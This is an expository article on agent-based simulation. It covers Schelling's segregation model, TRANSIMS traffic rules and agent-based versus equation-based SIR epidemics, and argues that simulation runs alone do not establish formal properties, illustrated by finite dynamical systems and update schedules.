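# Agent-based simulation of complex systems, and why simulation results alone do not prove formal properties

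## What an agent-based simulation is

An agent-based simulation is a computer program that represents each member of a system, called an agent, along with the rules by which agents affect each other, and computes how the agents change over time. Agents may stand for people in a city, brokers in a stock market, immune cells or molecules in a container, and they need not be able to think. Researchers write these programs when they know, or are willing to assume, how individuals behave and want to find out what many of them will do together. Ecologists usually speak of individual-based models, and Laubenbacher, Jarrah and colleagues (2008) prefer the term "interaction-based" in *A Mathematical Formalism for Agent-Based Modeling*, but the method is the same.

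Agent-based simulations are usually used to study "complex systems", a term with no agreed definition. According to Laubenbacher and colleagues, in practice people call a system complex when its agents are very numerous, interact in complicated ways, or differ a good deal from one another. Two colliding billiard balls interact but are not called complex. Researchers often understand the local interactions in a complex system quite well but know little about the behaviour of the whole.

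### Schelling's checkerboard

The best-known example began without a computer. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know how much residential segregation could arise merely from people's choices about whom to live near, with nobody organising it and no help from differences in income. In Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) the city is a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, and the residents are tokens of two kinds, stars and zeros. For his first trial on the board he scattered 138 tokens at random over the 208 squares and left the rest vacant. The rules were these:

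1. A token's neighbourhood is the eight squares around it (five at the edge of the board, three in a corner).
2. A token is content if at least half of the tokens in its neighbourhood are of its own kind. Vacant squares do not count.
3. A discontent token moves to the nearest vacant square where it would be content. Distance is the number of squares crossed horizontally and vertically.
4. The tokens take turns until nobody is discontent.

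Each token here is an agent. An agent's state is whatever the program has to record about it, which here means its kind, which never changes, and its square, which may change. A rule is local if it uses only the agent's own state and the states of the agents in its neighbourhood. Rule 2 is local, but Rule 3 is not quite local because a token may have to search far across the board. The configuration is the list of all agents' states at one moment, which for Schelling's model amounts to a complete picture of the board.

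Suppose a star in the middle of the board is surrounded by three stars and five zeros. Its share of like neighbours is 3/8, which is less than half, so it is discontent and must move. It would have stayed with four stars and four zeros around it, or with three stars, three zeros and two vacant squares, because vacant squares are not counted and its share would have been half in either case. Suppose the nearest vacant square, two steps away, has two stars and three zeros around it. A share of 2/5 is still too low. The next nearest, three steps away, has three stars and two zeros around it, so the star moves there, where its share is 3/5.

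The move also changes the neighbourhoods of the tokens left behind. A neighbouring star that had four like neighbours out of eight now has three out of seven, about 43 per cent, and becomes discontent. A neighbouring zero that had three zeros and four stars around it now has three of each, and is content. Most of the model's interest lies in this knock-on effect, which is easy to follow for one move but very hard to work out in the head over fifty.

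At the start of Schelling's trial, 43 of the 138 tokens were discontent and the two kinds were about evenly mixed. On average, 53 per cent of a zero's neighbours were zeros, and 46 per cent of a star's were stars. Schelling moved discontent tokens, working roughly from the upper left to the lower right, until every token was content. The average neighbourhood, counting the token at its centre, was then 90 per cent one kind, and two-thirds of the tokens had no neighbour of the other kind, although the rule required no more than half of a token's neighbours to be like it. When Schelling lowered the requirement to about a third, the tokens sorted only slightly, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one, compared with four or more when the requirement was half.

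The schedule is the order in which agents update. Schelling tried a second schedule on the same starting board, working from the centre outwards, and got a different final configuration. It was again strongly sorted but more fragmented: about 40 per cent of the tokens had no neighbour of the other kind, compared with two-thirds under the first schedule. He judged that the order of moves matters very much for the particular outcome but not very much for its character. Other models draw a fresh random order in every round, or update all agents at once based on the previous configuration. Updating all at once would need an extra rule on the checkerboard, since two tokens could pick the same vacant square.

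Schelling did all this by hand and eye, with no exact rule for the order of moves, and he told readers that they could repeat it in about ten minutes with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a large sheet of paper. Someone moving coins can settle small questions without noticing them, but a programmer has to decide each one or leave it to the programming language's default behavior. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, found two such questions that the published rules leave open. Schelling did not specify what happens when two satisfactory squares are equally near, or what a discontent token does when no square would satisfy it. Hegselmann suggests a random choice in the first case and staying put in the second, which are sensible rules but additions to Schelling's model.

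### Runs and random seeds

A run is one execution of the program. It starts from one initial configuration with one set of parameters (for Schelling's model, the size of the board, the number of tokens and the share of like neighbours each token requires) and produces a sequence of configurations. Researchers run the program again, usually many times, and draw their conclusions about the system from the output, which is the sense in which Laubenbacher and colleagues say that the program is the model.

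A model is deterministic if its current configuration and rules determine every later configuration. Schelling's model is deterministic if the order of moves and the method of breaking ties are fixed. Chance then affects only the initial placement of the tokens. In a stochastic model, the rules themselves involve chance, so the same configuration can have several possible successors, each with its own probability.

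Computer programs usually imitate chance by using a fixed calculation to generate "random" numbers from a starting number called the random seed. Running the same program with the same seed and inputs repeats every draw and therefore the whole run, which is useful for reproducing unexpected behavior. A different seed gives a different sequence of draws. So a full description of one run of a stochastic model includes its seed, initial configuration, and parameters.

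### Traffic in a whole city

TRANSIMS, the Transportation Analysis and Simulation System, is a stochastic model on a far larger scale. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory developed it for transport planning, and analysts have used it to study Portland, Washington and the Dallas–Fort Worth area. Nagel and Rickert, in *Parallel implementation of the TRANSIMS micro-simulation*, write that it is intended for whole regions with several million travellers; one road network they used for Portland has 20,024 links and a more detailed one has 200,000. The program first generates individual households from demographic data, gives each person a list of activities for the day, and chooses routes between them. It then simulates everybody carrying out these plans at the same time, which produces congestion. Good plans have to suit the congestion they help cause, so a study needs about fifty runs,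 with some travellers changing their plans after each, before plans and congestion are consistent.

The driving rules underneath are very simple. Nagel, Stretz and colleagues, in *TRANSIMS traffic flow characteristics*, divide each lane into cells 7.5 metres long, the space one car takes up in a jam. A cell is empty or holds one car. Speeds are whole numbers from 0 to 5 cells per second, so the top speed is 37.5 metres per second, or 135 kilometres per hour. Every second, the program compares each car's speed with its gap, the number of empty cells ahead:

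- If the speed is equal to or greater than the gap, the new speed is the gap.
- If the speed is less than the gap and below 5, the car speeds up by 1.
- If the speed is 5 and the gap is larger than that, the car stays at 5.

In all three cases, the car then slows by one unit with a fixed probability, though never below zero. After that, every car moves forward by its new speed.

Suppose the probability of random slowing is 0.2, and a car travelling at speed 3 has two empty cells in front of it. With probability 0.8 its speed drops to 2 and it advances 15 metres; otherwise its speed drops to 1 and it advances 7.5 metres. It cannot hit the car ahead, because it never moves further than its gap. On an empty road, a car at full speed fluctuates between 5 and 4 and averages 4.8 cells per second, about 130 kilometres per hour. Laubenbacher and colleagues call the random slowing an important element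 in producing realistic traffic. The approach goes back to Nagel and Schreckenberg's *A cellular automaton model for freeway traffic* (1992).

The program applies these rules to all cars simultaneously, storing the complete old configuration and computing every car's new speed from it. On three-lane roads, the developers met the same problem that simultaneous moves would cause on Schelling's board, because a car in the left lane and a car in the right lane can both decide to move into the same middle cell. They solved it by allowing lane changes to the left only in even-numbered seconds and to the right only in odd-numbered ones. This rule isn't meant to describe how drivers behave, but it is typical of the decisions that go into a working simulation.

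The person describing a model chooses what counts as an agent. In their description of the traffic simulation TRANSIMS, Laubenbacher and colleagues treat the road cells as the agents, rather than the drivers. A cell's state records whether a car is on it and how fast that car is going, so a journey across town is a long series of changes in the states of neighbouring cells. The advantage is that a cell's neighbours stay the same, whereas a car's change as it moves. Similarly, in their description of CImmSim, a simulation of the immune system, each agent is a small volume of lymph tissue, and its state is a set of counts of the immune cells and pathogens inside it.

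TRANSIMS is also a time-stepped simulation, in which the clock advances by a fixed amount, here one second, and the program updates the system at every step. In the alternative, event-driven simulation, the program keeps a list of upcoming events in order of time. It carries out the earliest event, adds any later events that this one causes, and moves the clock straight to the next event on the list. This works well for queues. If a customer reaches a counter at 10:02 and nothing else happens until the clerk finishes at 10:07, the program can skip the five minutes in between. Modelers usually choose the method that will run faster for the system in question.

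A formal property is a precisely stated claim about a model's behaviour that one could prove or refute from the model's definition. For example, a planner's question about whether light traffic will turn into gridlock can be made into the claim that a given model, started from configuration C, will at some point reach configuration C′, where C is a particular state of the roads at dawn and C′ a particular state of heavy congestion. Similarly, "mild preferences lead to segregation" becomes a formal property only after somebody has fixed the board, the rules, the schedule and a measure of segregation. This is why mathematicians begin by rewriting a simulation as a mathematical object, and they have proved theorems about some versions of Schelling's model.

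### From paper grids to toolkits

The grid of cells in TRANSIMS descends from the cellular automaton, which the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann introduced as a biologically inspired model of computation. A cellular automaton is a regular grid on which each cell computes its next state from its own state and those of its neighbours. John Conway's Game of Life later made the idea popular. The psychologist James Sakoda built the first checkerboard model of social life, including an early version in his 1949 dissertation and publishing a full one in 1971. His pieces have positive, neutral or negative attitudes towards their own group and the other group. They move towards better positions, taking every piece on the board into account but giving nearer ones more weight. Hegselmann argues that Schelling's model is, with some qualifications, a special case of Sakoda's, and that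 Sakoda's came first, since Schelling's first appeared in *Models of Segregation* (1969), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation. Sakoda's article was cited twice in its first ten years, while Schelling's became the standard introduction to the subject.

Agent-based simulation became common only in the 1990s, when researchers had computers fast enough for it. In the mid-1990s, a team at the Santa Fe Institute began developing Swarm, a general software package for building such models. In 1996, Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published Sugarscape, an artificial society whose agents roam a grid gathering sugar and, in some versions, trade, have offspring and infect one another. Toolkits in use today include NetLogo, which dates from 1999, and Mesa, a Python library.

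*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) includes the relevant code from Mesa's example Schelling model. Schelling moved unhappy tokens to the nearest empty cell that satisfied them, but Mesa's model moves an unhappy agent to a random empty cell anywhere on the grid, so the agent may well land somewhere just as bad and have to move again. An agent with no neighbours, whose share of like neighbours is zero divided by zero, counts as unhappy. Blando and colleagues then changed one agent so that a language model reads short descriptions of the agent's neighbours and counts how many are like and unlike it. They kept the threshold and the rule for moving the same.

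## How a simulation takes the place of a global model

A global model describes a whole system by a few aggregate quantities, such as the number of people with a disease or the density of cars along a road. It usually consists of differential equations for how those quantities change. For many complex systems, nobody knows these equations, and Laubenbacher and colleagues describe agent-based simulations as taking their place.

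Epidemics illustrate well what researchers gain and lose by replacing a global model with a simulation, because the simplest epidemics can be described by either a global model or an agent-based one.

### An epidemic in three equations

Kermack and McKendrick published the standard global model of an epidemic in 1927. It divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, hence the name SIR. Recovered people are immune, and nobody is born, dies or moves away. If s, i and r are the fractions of the population in each group, then

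ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

Here β is the rate at which an infected person has contacts close enough to pass on the disease. Only a fraction s of those contacts are with susceptible people, so new infections occur at the rate βsi. Infected people recover at the rate γ, so the average infection lasts 1/γ. With β = 2 and γ = 1 per week, an infected person has two such contacts on average before recovering.

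The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects while almost everybody else is still susceptible. The second equation is equivalent to di/dt = γi(R0s − 1). Since s is close to 1 at the start, infections rise at first if R0 is above 1 and fall from the beginning if it is below 1. Britton (2009), in *Stochastic epidemic models*, works out an example of each case, with 1 per cent of the population infected at the start. About 58 per cent of people eventually catch the disease when R0 is 1.5, but only another 0.9 per cent do when R0 is 0.5.

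The equations also give the final size of the epidemic, with no need to follow its course. Dividing the first equation by the third removes time and leaves ds/dr = −R0s, so s shrinks exponentially as r grows. When the epidemic is over nobody is infected, and everyone who caught the disease is in the recovered group. If z is that fraction, and the fraction infected at the start was negligible, then

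z = 1 − exp(−R0z)

One can solve this by trial. For R0 = 2, substituting 0.8 into the right-hand side gives 0.798, and substituting that gives 0.797, where the value settles. About 80 per cent of the population therefore catches the disease. The rest avoid infection because, towards the end, most of an infected person's contacts are with people who have already had it.

### The same epidemic with agents

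The agent-based version has n agents, each susceptible, infected or recovered. An infected agent makes contacts at rate β, each with an agent picked at random from the whole population, and infects that agent if it is susceptible. Each infection lasts an exponentially distributed time with mean 1/γ, so an infected agent's chance of recovering in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it has been ill. With S susceptible and I infected agents, infections occur at rate βSI/n and recoveries at rate γI. The program draws the time of the next event from these rates, changes the state of one agent, recalculates the rates, and repeats until no agent is infected.

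*Basic stochastic transmission models and their inference* (Britton, 2018) shows ten runs of this model with 100,000 agents, β = 2, γ = 1 and a single initial case. Five of the ten outbreaks died out quickly. At R0 = 2, however, the equations always produce a large epidemic, however small the infected fraction is at the start.

The figure of one half is no accident of those ten runs. The first infected agent infects others at the rate 2 and recovers at the rate 1, so with probability 1/3 it recovers before infecting anyone. With probability 2/3 it infects somebody first. There are then two infected agents, and the outbreak dies out only if the chains of infection from both of them do. If q is the probability that a chain starting from one agent dies out, then

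q = 1/3 + (2/3)q²

The solutions are 1 and 1/2, and the theory of branching processes (populations whose members reproduce independently) shows that the smaller one is correct. For any R0 above 1, the same reasoning gives q = 1/R0. This reasoning assumes that no two early contacts reach the same agent, which is very nearly true in a large population. If the outbreak starts from several cases, all their chains have to die out, so with ten cases at R0 = 2 the probability that the outbreak dies out is one in 1,024.

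Changing how the duration of infection varies can greatly change q without changing the final size. If every infection lasts exactly one week, a large outbreak still reaches about 80 per cent of the population, but now only about 20 per cent of outbreaks die out early. With exponential durations, many infections are very short, and an outbreak is likely to end if its first few cases are short. According to *Epidemic modelling* (2008), variation in the infectious period matters as much as R0 for the chance of a major outbreak.

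### When the equations follow from the agents

The two versions are still closely related. In the agent-based model, the average number of susceptible agents falls at the rate (β/n) × E[SI], where E[SI] is the average of the product of S and I over all possible runs. The SIR equations replace E[SI] with the product of the two averages, which is generally a different number. Suppose two runs are equally likely. At some moment, one has s = 1 and i = 0 because the disease has died out, and the other has s = 0.5 and i = 0.2. The average of the products is 0.05, but the product of the averages is 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. The substitution is accurate only if all runs stay close to one another.

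Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 that they do so in a large enough population, under certain conditions. Beck and Armbruster (2015), in *Elementary proof of convergence to the mean-field model for the SIR process*, give a simpler proof of a similar result. They assume that every agent can infect every other, at the rate β/n for each pair, and that the fractions susceptible and infected at the start approach fixed values as the population size n grows. Then, over any finite period, the average squared difference between the agents' fractions and the solution of the SIR equations goes to zero as n grows. This is called the mean-field limit because each agent in effect responds only to the average state of the population.

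A theorem about a limit may provide very little information about a population of a given size. Beck and Armbruster's proof includes an explicit bound on the error, but with β = 2 and γ = 1 the bound is informative for the first week only with more than about 2 × 10¹⁹ agents. The actual agreement is far better than the bound implies. Britton puts the random variation in the final size of a major outbreak on the order of 1/√n, or about one percentage point for 10,000 agents.

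The outbreaks that die out are also consistent with Kurtz's theorem. With a single initial case, the infected fraction starts at 1/n, which goes to zero as n grows, and the SIR equations started from zero stay at zero. The theorem therefore implies only that, over any fixed period, the infected fraction goes to zero as n grows. This holds even for the outbreaks that eventually take off, since they need longer to reach a noticeable share of a larger population.

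### Where the equations fail

Small numbers of infected people cause problems for the equations at the end of an epidemic as well as at the beginning. Britton adds births and deaths to the SIR equations, so that new susceptible people keep arriving, and the infected fraction settles at a constant level if R0 is above 1. For a disease that lasts a week, with R0 = 2 and an average lifetime of 75 years, his formula gives a level of about 0.013 per cent, or a constant 1.3 infected people in a town of 10,000. An agent-based program counts whole people, so the number infected can reach zero by chance, and the disease is then gone. *Epidemic Extinction in a Continuous SIRS Model with Vaccination* (2026) covers a disease to which people gradually lose immunity. Its agent-based model, included for comparison, converges to the equations as the population grows, but outbreaks still go extinct in finite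 populations. *Coevolution of epidemic dynamics and network topology driven by disease fatality* (2026) reports a similar result for a changing network of contacts, where the equations described the average behaviour but missed extinctions.

Local contact can cause a larger error in the global model, and a bigger population does not remove it. In an extreme case, people stand in a large ring and each meets only their two neighbours. If β is still 2 and γ is still 1, and contacts are divided equally between the neighbours, an infected person contacts each neighbour at rate 1 and recovers at rate 1. A susceptible neighbour therefore catches the disease with probability 1/2. The infection spreads from the first case in both directions, with an even chance of stopping at each step, so on average it reaches one person on each side. The average outbreak is three people, whether the ring holds a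 thousand or a million, while the SIR equations with the same β and γ predict that 80 per cent of the population will be infected.

*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) compares an agent-based epidemic model with the SIR equations. In the agent-based model, an agent's risk of infection depends on the number of infected agents in its neighbourhood, and the link with the SIR equations becomes exact when that neighbourhood is the whole population. Otherwise, an equation for the number of infected people has to include the number of neighbouring pairs in which one person is infected and the other susceptible. The equation for pairs needs the number of triples, and so on. *From Agent-Based Markov Dynamics to Hierarchical Closures on Networks* (2026) states more generally that simple descriptions are easy to complete only if correlations between individuals are negligible.

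Differences between people are often easier to handle. Modellers can divide the population into types, such as children and adults, and write equations for each. R0 is then the largest eigenvalue of a table showing how many people of each type an infected person of each type infects on average. *Mean-Field Approximation of Dynamics on Networks* (2025) derives such equations for networks, such as by grouping people according to how many contacts they have. With three disease states and ten groups, this takes thirty equations. Modellers can keep splitting the groups, but once each contains only one person, the global model has about as many parts as the simulation.

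### The case for simulating

An agent-based program can represent rings, households and unusual individuals without any of this work. *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) describes this more direct correspondence between real entities and parts of the model as the approach's distinguishing feature. Someone who knows that nurses in a hospital move between wards can put that into the program directly, without first working out how it affects β.

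Simulations can also answer questions about particular individuals. Laubenbacher and colleagues compare TRANSIMS, the traffic simulation, with older models that treat traffic like a fluid. The older models are good at showing how jams form on simple stretches of road, where a jam appears as a shock wave, but they don't scale up to a large city. Even if they did, they would give only the density of cars at each place and time. A planner who wants to know which commuters will be late when a bridge closes, and where those commuters live, needs a model that represents each commuter individually.

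Economists have a further reason to use simulations, because they often choose their assumptions to make the resulting equations solvable. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, recommend agents as a way of relaxing such assumptions. A rule that a firm raises production by 10 per cent whenever its stocks fall below a certain level takes a line or two of code, but it can be very awkward in a model that has to be solved on paper. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007), in *Computing the Perfect Model*, give the example of an artificial stock market by LeBaron, Arthur and Palmer, with one safe asset and one risky one. If all the traders are equally averse to risk, a single representative trader can stand in for them and the equilibrium can be worked out by hand. In the simulation, each trader keeps a personal set of forecasting rules, checks how accurate they have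 been, and from time to time discards the worst and recombines the others. Nobody has found it easy to derive the results of that version from equations.

### What is lost

The threshold at R0 = 1 holds for every β and γ, and other general results follow from it. Vaccinating a fraction v of the population with a perfect vaccine reduces the reproduction number to (1 − v)R0, so vaccinating a fraction 1 − 1/R0 is enough to prevent a major outbreak. For any disease that fits the model's assumptions, that is half the population at R0 = 2 and two-thirds at R0 = 3.

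A run is a deduction that covers only one case. Someone who had the program but not the equations would have to try many values of β and γ, notice that only their ratio seemed to matter, and then search for the ratio at which large outbreaks begin. That threshold is hard to find by running simulations. At R0 = 1.1, just above it, about 91 per cent of outbreaks that start from a single case die out. Twenty runs therefore have roughly a 15 per cent chance of producing no major outbreak, which would suggest that the threshold is higher than it is.

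Adding parameters makes the search much longer. Trying ten values of each takes 100 combinations for two parameters and a million for six, before repeating any with different seeds. Axtell and Farmer list this exponential growth, the "curse of dimensionality", among the main challenges for agent-based modelling, but add that it also affects other kinds of model and that some agent-based models have very few parameters. Shoukat and Moghadas (2020), in *Agent-Based Modelling*, count the lack of a well-established theory as a drawback of the method. Differential equations have standard techniques for determining whether a system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, and at which parameter values its behaviour changes qualitatively, as the epidemic's does at R0 = 1. Shoukat and Moghadas still reject the idea that agent-based models are beyond formal analysis, because a program defines mathematical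 functions from inputs to outputs.

### The economists' complaint

Economists have pressed this objection harder than most. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski searched five of the most prestigious economics journals for papers with "simulation" in the title and found 47 in one database and 112 in another. Many of these were about statistical methods, and many dated from the 1960s. Economists readily use computers to calculate an equilibrium that no formula gives, but Lehtinen and Kuorikoski argue that they resist simulation because they think of understanding as deriving a result from a few basic principles, and in a simulation the steps between assumptions and result are hard to see.

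Richiardi (2004), in *The promises and perils of Agent-Based Computational Economics*, sums up the complaint as the claim that simulations "do not prove anything". A result derived on paper depends on the model's assumptions, but a simulation result also depends on the parameter values chosen for the run, so it is hard to infer a general law from a collection of simulation results. Leombruni and Richiardi (2005), in *Why are economists sceptical about agent-based simulations?*, discuss this problem and the difficulty of fitting the models to data, and argue that both can be solved.

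Richiardi's main reply is that researchers can estimate the missing law by running the program at many well-chosen parameter values and fitting a statistical formula, called a metamodel, to the output. This is useful, but the formula's reliability depends on which values were run. For example, the final size of an SIR epidemic is about 58 per cent at R0 = 1.5 and 94 per cent at R0 = 3. A straight line through those two points gives 46 per cent at R0 = 1, where the correct answer is zero. Richiardi accepts that a metamodel can fail when behaviour changes abruptly, but answers that researchers can include any value in the relevant range in their experiments. He adds that unusual combinations of parameters seldom matter unless rare events are the subject, and that faster computers keep making the search easier. This is reasonable advice, and following it makes large errors at values that were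 not run less likely, but it cannot rule them out.

He also points out that our knowledge of the real world has the same weakness, since even the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow rests on past cases. I find this less persuasive as a defence of simulation, because we can read the rules of a program, which we can't do for the real world, and may reasonably hope to prove something from them.

Some researchers now use simulations to obtain the global equations. *Equation Learning for multiscale models of infectious diseases* (2026) applies the technique to a simulation of infection inside the body, where the standard mean-field equations would fail because neighbouring sites affect each other. The researchers average the output of the agent-based model, list the terms that the equations might contain, and use regression to choose among them. *Enhancing generalizability of model discovery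 across parameter space with multi-experiment equation learning* (2025) addresses the economists' worry more directly. Its agents move, multiply and die on a grid. The mean-field equation describes them accurately only for some parameter values, so the method learns from simulations at several of them. The learned equations are much quicker to use than the simulation, but they are still estimates from a finite number of runs.

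Another reply, from Axtell and Farmer, is that agent-based modelling complements conventional economics, with a few caveats. They concede that mainstream economists don't yet use it widely. Farmer, writing separately, cites an agent-based model that successfully predicted the economic effects of the Covid pandemic and another that forecasts about as accurately as mainstream macroeconomic models. Good forecasts are a reason to take those models seriously, but they don't prove that the results of a set of runs hold in general.

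Galán and colleagues also see mathematical analysis and simulation as complementary. Epidemic models are an example. The proof that a fraction 1/R0 of outbreaks die out holds for every R0 above 1, but only in the limit of a very large population. Britton therefore simulated 10,000 outbreaks at R0 = 1.5 in a population of 1,000. Of these, 67.8 per cent stayed small, compared with the predicted 66.7 per cent, and the rest clustered around the predicted 583 cases.

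## Writing an agent-based simulation as a mathematical object

The theorems about epidemics were possible because the agent-based version of SIR can be defined in a few lines of probability. Most agent-based simulations exist only as code, and a proof has to start from a mathematical definition. Laubenbacher and colleagues propose rewriting simulations as finite dynamical systems, in which a map from a finite set of configurations to itself is applied repeatedly.

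### From rules to a map

The agents are numbered from 1 to n, and X is the finite set of states an agent can have. A configuration is a list (x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ ∈ X is the state of agent i. Each agent i has a local function fᵢ that maps the current states of i and its neighbours to i's next state. The dependency graph has one point for each agent and an arrow from i to j whenever fⱼ uses xᵢ. In many models influence is mutual, so plain lines can replace the arrows.

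The modeller also has to choose a schedule. If all agents update at once (parallel update), the map is

Φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = (f₁(x₁, …, xₙ), …, fₙ(x₁, …, xₙ))

Under sequential update, the agents take turns in a fixed order π, and each responds to the changes made by those before it. One full round of turns gives a map Φ_π. Under either schedule, a run is the sequence x, Φ(x), Φ(Φ(x)) and so on.

The phase space represents all runs at once. It has a point for every configuration and an arrow from each configuration to its successor, so exactly one arrow leaves each point. Since there are finitely many points, every run eventually returns to a configuration it has already visited and repeats from then on. It has then reached either a cycle or a fixed point, which is a configuration that is its own successor. Some configurations may have no predecessor, so they can occur only at the start of a run.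 Adiga, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Validating Agent-Based Models of Large Networked Systems*, use the traditional name for such a configuration, a Garden of Eden.

A small example comes from Hinkelmann, Murrugarra and colleagues (2010), in *A Mathematical Framework for Agent Based Models of Complex Biological Networks*. It has two agents with states 0, 1 and 2, and its arithmetic is modulo 3, so that 2 + 2 = 1. The rules are f₁ = 1 − x₁x₂ and f₂ = 1 + 2x₂, and both agents update at once. Working out the successor of each of the nine configurations gives the whole phase space:

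- (0,2) → (1,2) → (2,2) → (0,2)
- (0,0) → (1,1) → (0,0)
- (0,1) → (1,0) → (1,1)
- (2,1) → (2,0) → (1,1)

If the second agent starts at 2, the run repeats a cycle of length three. From any other start, it eventually alternates between (0,0) and (1,1). These two cases cover every start, so further runs of the program cannot add anything.

Cellular automata with finitely many cells are the special case in which the dependency graph is a regular grid, every cell has the same local function and all cells update in parallel. This excludes the Game of Life on an unlimited board, which mathematicians often study, because that board has infinitely many configurations.

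### Rules as polynomials

Hinkelmann and colleagues concede that calling a model a function from configurations to configurations achieves little by itself. Their framework, like that of Laubenbacher and colleagues, therefore adds arithmetic by assuming that the states form a finite field. This is a finite number system, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime, where one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. Every local function can then be written as a polynomial.

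With states 0 and 1 and arithmetic modulo 2, "x and y" is xy, "not x" is 1 + x, and "x or y" is x + y + xy. The majority of three votes is xy + yz + xz. In a field with q elements, the general recipe relies on the fact that a^(q−1) = 1 for every a except zero. The expression 1 − (x − c)^(q−1) is therefore 1 if x = c and 0 otherwise. Multiplying one such expression for each agent gives a polynomial that equals 1 at a single configuration c and 0 at all the others. Any function g is then a sum of these, each multiplied by the value that g should have there:

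g(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ g(c₁, …, cₙ) × Π (1 − (xᵢ − cᵢ)^(q−1))

The sum runs over all configurations c, and the product over all agents i.

The number of elements in a finite field must be a prime or a power of a prime. A TRANSIMS cell, leaving aside routes and lane changes, has seven states (empty, or one of six speeds), so the modeller can use arithmetic modulo 7. For an agent with six states, the modeller can add a seventh that duplicates one of the others.

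The fixed points of a model are the solutions of the polynomial equations fᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) = xᵢ, and computer algebra software can look for them without running the model. Hinkelmann and colleagues find the steady configurations of the Game of Life this way. Polynomials also make it possible to compare programs. Each function has only one polynomial with every exponent below q, so two programs have the same rules exactly when their polynomials match. Hinkelmann and colleagues use this method to compare two implementations of a published model of butterfly migration. The polynomials would differ even if the programs disagreed only on a rare combination of inputs, which ordinary testing could miss.

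Translating a model into polynomials can expose gaps in its description, like those Hegselmann found in Schelling's rules, because a polynomial has a value for every combination of inputs.

### An election decided by the schedule

Laubenbacher and colleagues use a small voting game to show how much can depend on the schedule. Five voters choose between candidate 0 and candidate 1. Voter a is friends with b, c, d and e, who are not friends with one another, so the dependency graph is a star with a at the centre. When a voter's turn comes, they vote for whichever candidate has the majority among themselves and their friends, and a tie goes to candidate 1. At the start, only a prefers candidate 1.

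An outer voter considers two preferences, their own and the centre's. Because ties go to candidate 1, an outer voter chooses candidate 1 if either preference is 1. The centre considers all five preferences and chooses candidate 1 only if at least three of them are 1.

Any outer voter whose turn comes before the centre's finds a at 1 and switches to 1. If k of them vote before the centre, the centre counts 1 + k preferences for candidate 1. With k at least 2, the centre stays at 1 and everybody still to vote follows. With k equal to 0 or 1, the centre switches to 0, and the remaining outer voters have no reason to leave candidate 0. The centre is equally often first, second, third, fourth and last among the 120 possible orders, which gives 24 orders for each k:

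| Outer voters before the centre | Orders | Preferences for 1 that the centre counts | Votes for candidate 1 | Votes for candidate 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 1 of 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 24 | 2 of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 | 3 of 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 4 of 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |

Candidate 1 therefore wins in 72 of the 120 orders.

Suppose a programmer stores the voters in a list with the centre first, which is a natural way to store a star, and updates them in order. Candidate 0 then wins every run by five votes to none. If the centre is last, candidate 1 wins every run by the same margin. If the program shuffles the list before each election, candidate 1 wins about 60 per cent of runs. Under parallel update, the centre switches to 0 while all four outer voters switch to 1, so candidate 1 wins by four to one. None of these programs has a bug, and all of them fit the verbal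 rules ("everybody goes along with the majority of their friends") equally well.

Laubenbacher and colleagues say that they constructed the example to make this point, and that such sensitivities can be much harder to detect in real systems. Changes of schedule have overturned published results.

### Counting the maps

With 20 agents there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, too many to try, but many of them give the same map. Voters b and c are not friends, so neither one's rule uses the other's state. Swapping them when they vote consecutively therefore doesn't change the result from any starting configuration, so the orders b, c, a, d, e and c, b, a, d, e give the same map.

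The update order can affect the map only through which of two neighbours goes first. We can record this by drawing each line of the dependency graph as an arrow from the earlier agent to the later one. The arrows can never form a closed loop, since an agent on the loop would have to go before itself, so they form what is called an acyclic orientation of the graph. If two orders give the same arrows, one can be turned into the other by repeatedly swapping consecutive agents who are not neighbours, and these swaps don't change the map. The number of different maps is therefore at most the number of acyclic orientations, a theorem that Laubenbacher and colleagues take from work by Christian Reidys.

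The star has four lines and no loops, so all 2⁴ = 16 choices of arrows are acyclic. The 120 voting orders therefore give at most 16 maps.

With the majority rule, all 16 are different. If a and b start at 0 and the other three voters start at 1, the result shows whether b voted before the centre, a. If b voted first, it found only zeros and stayed at 0. Otherwise, a had already counted three preferences for candidate 1 and switched, so b switched too. Similar starting configurations work for c, d and e, so two orders with different arrows give different results from at least one start.

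The bound depends only on the graph. Five agents with no connections have one map, whatever order they act in. Five agents in a ring have at most 30, because only two of the 32 ways to draw the arrows form a loop. If all five are connected to one another, the bound is 120, which is simply the number of possible orders. *Update Sequence Stability in Graph Dynamical Systems* (2009) treats the number of different maps as a measure of a model's stability under changes of schedule. For any graph, some rules reach the bound, such as "take state 1 only if you and all your neighbours are at 0". Other rules fall far short of it. For example, if every agent ignores its neighbours, all orders give the same map.

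Different maps may also have phase spaces of the same shape. *Cycle Equivalence of Graph Dynamical Systems* (2008) calls two maps dynamically equivalent if relabelling the configurations turns one phase space into the other. Swapping the names of b and c does this for many of the voting maps. The phase spaces of the 16 maps have only five shapes, one for each possible number of outer voters who come before the centre.

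All 16 maps have the same 12 fixed points. At a fixed point no agent's rule would change its state, so the order of turns does not matter. The same is true of any model in which each agent has one turn per round. In the voting game, one fixed point is a unanimous vote for candidate 1. In the other 11, the centre and at least two outer voters are at 0. None of the maps has a longer cycle, so every run ends at one of the 12 fixed points, and the schedule affects only which one a given start reaches.

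Parallel update can create cycles that sequential update does not have. Suppose two agents each copy the other, starting from (0,1). They swap states forever if they update together, but if they take turns, the first one copies the second and they agree from then on.

### Working out the phase space from the rules

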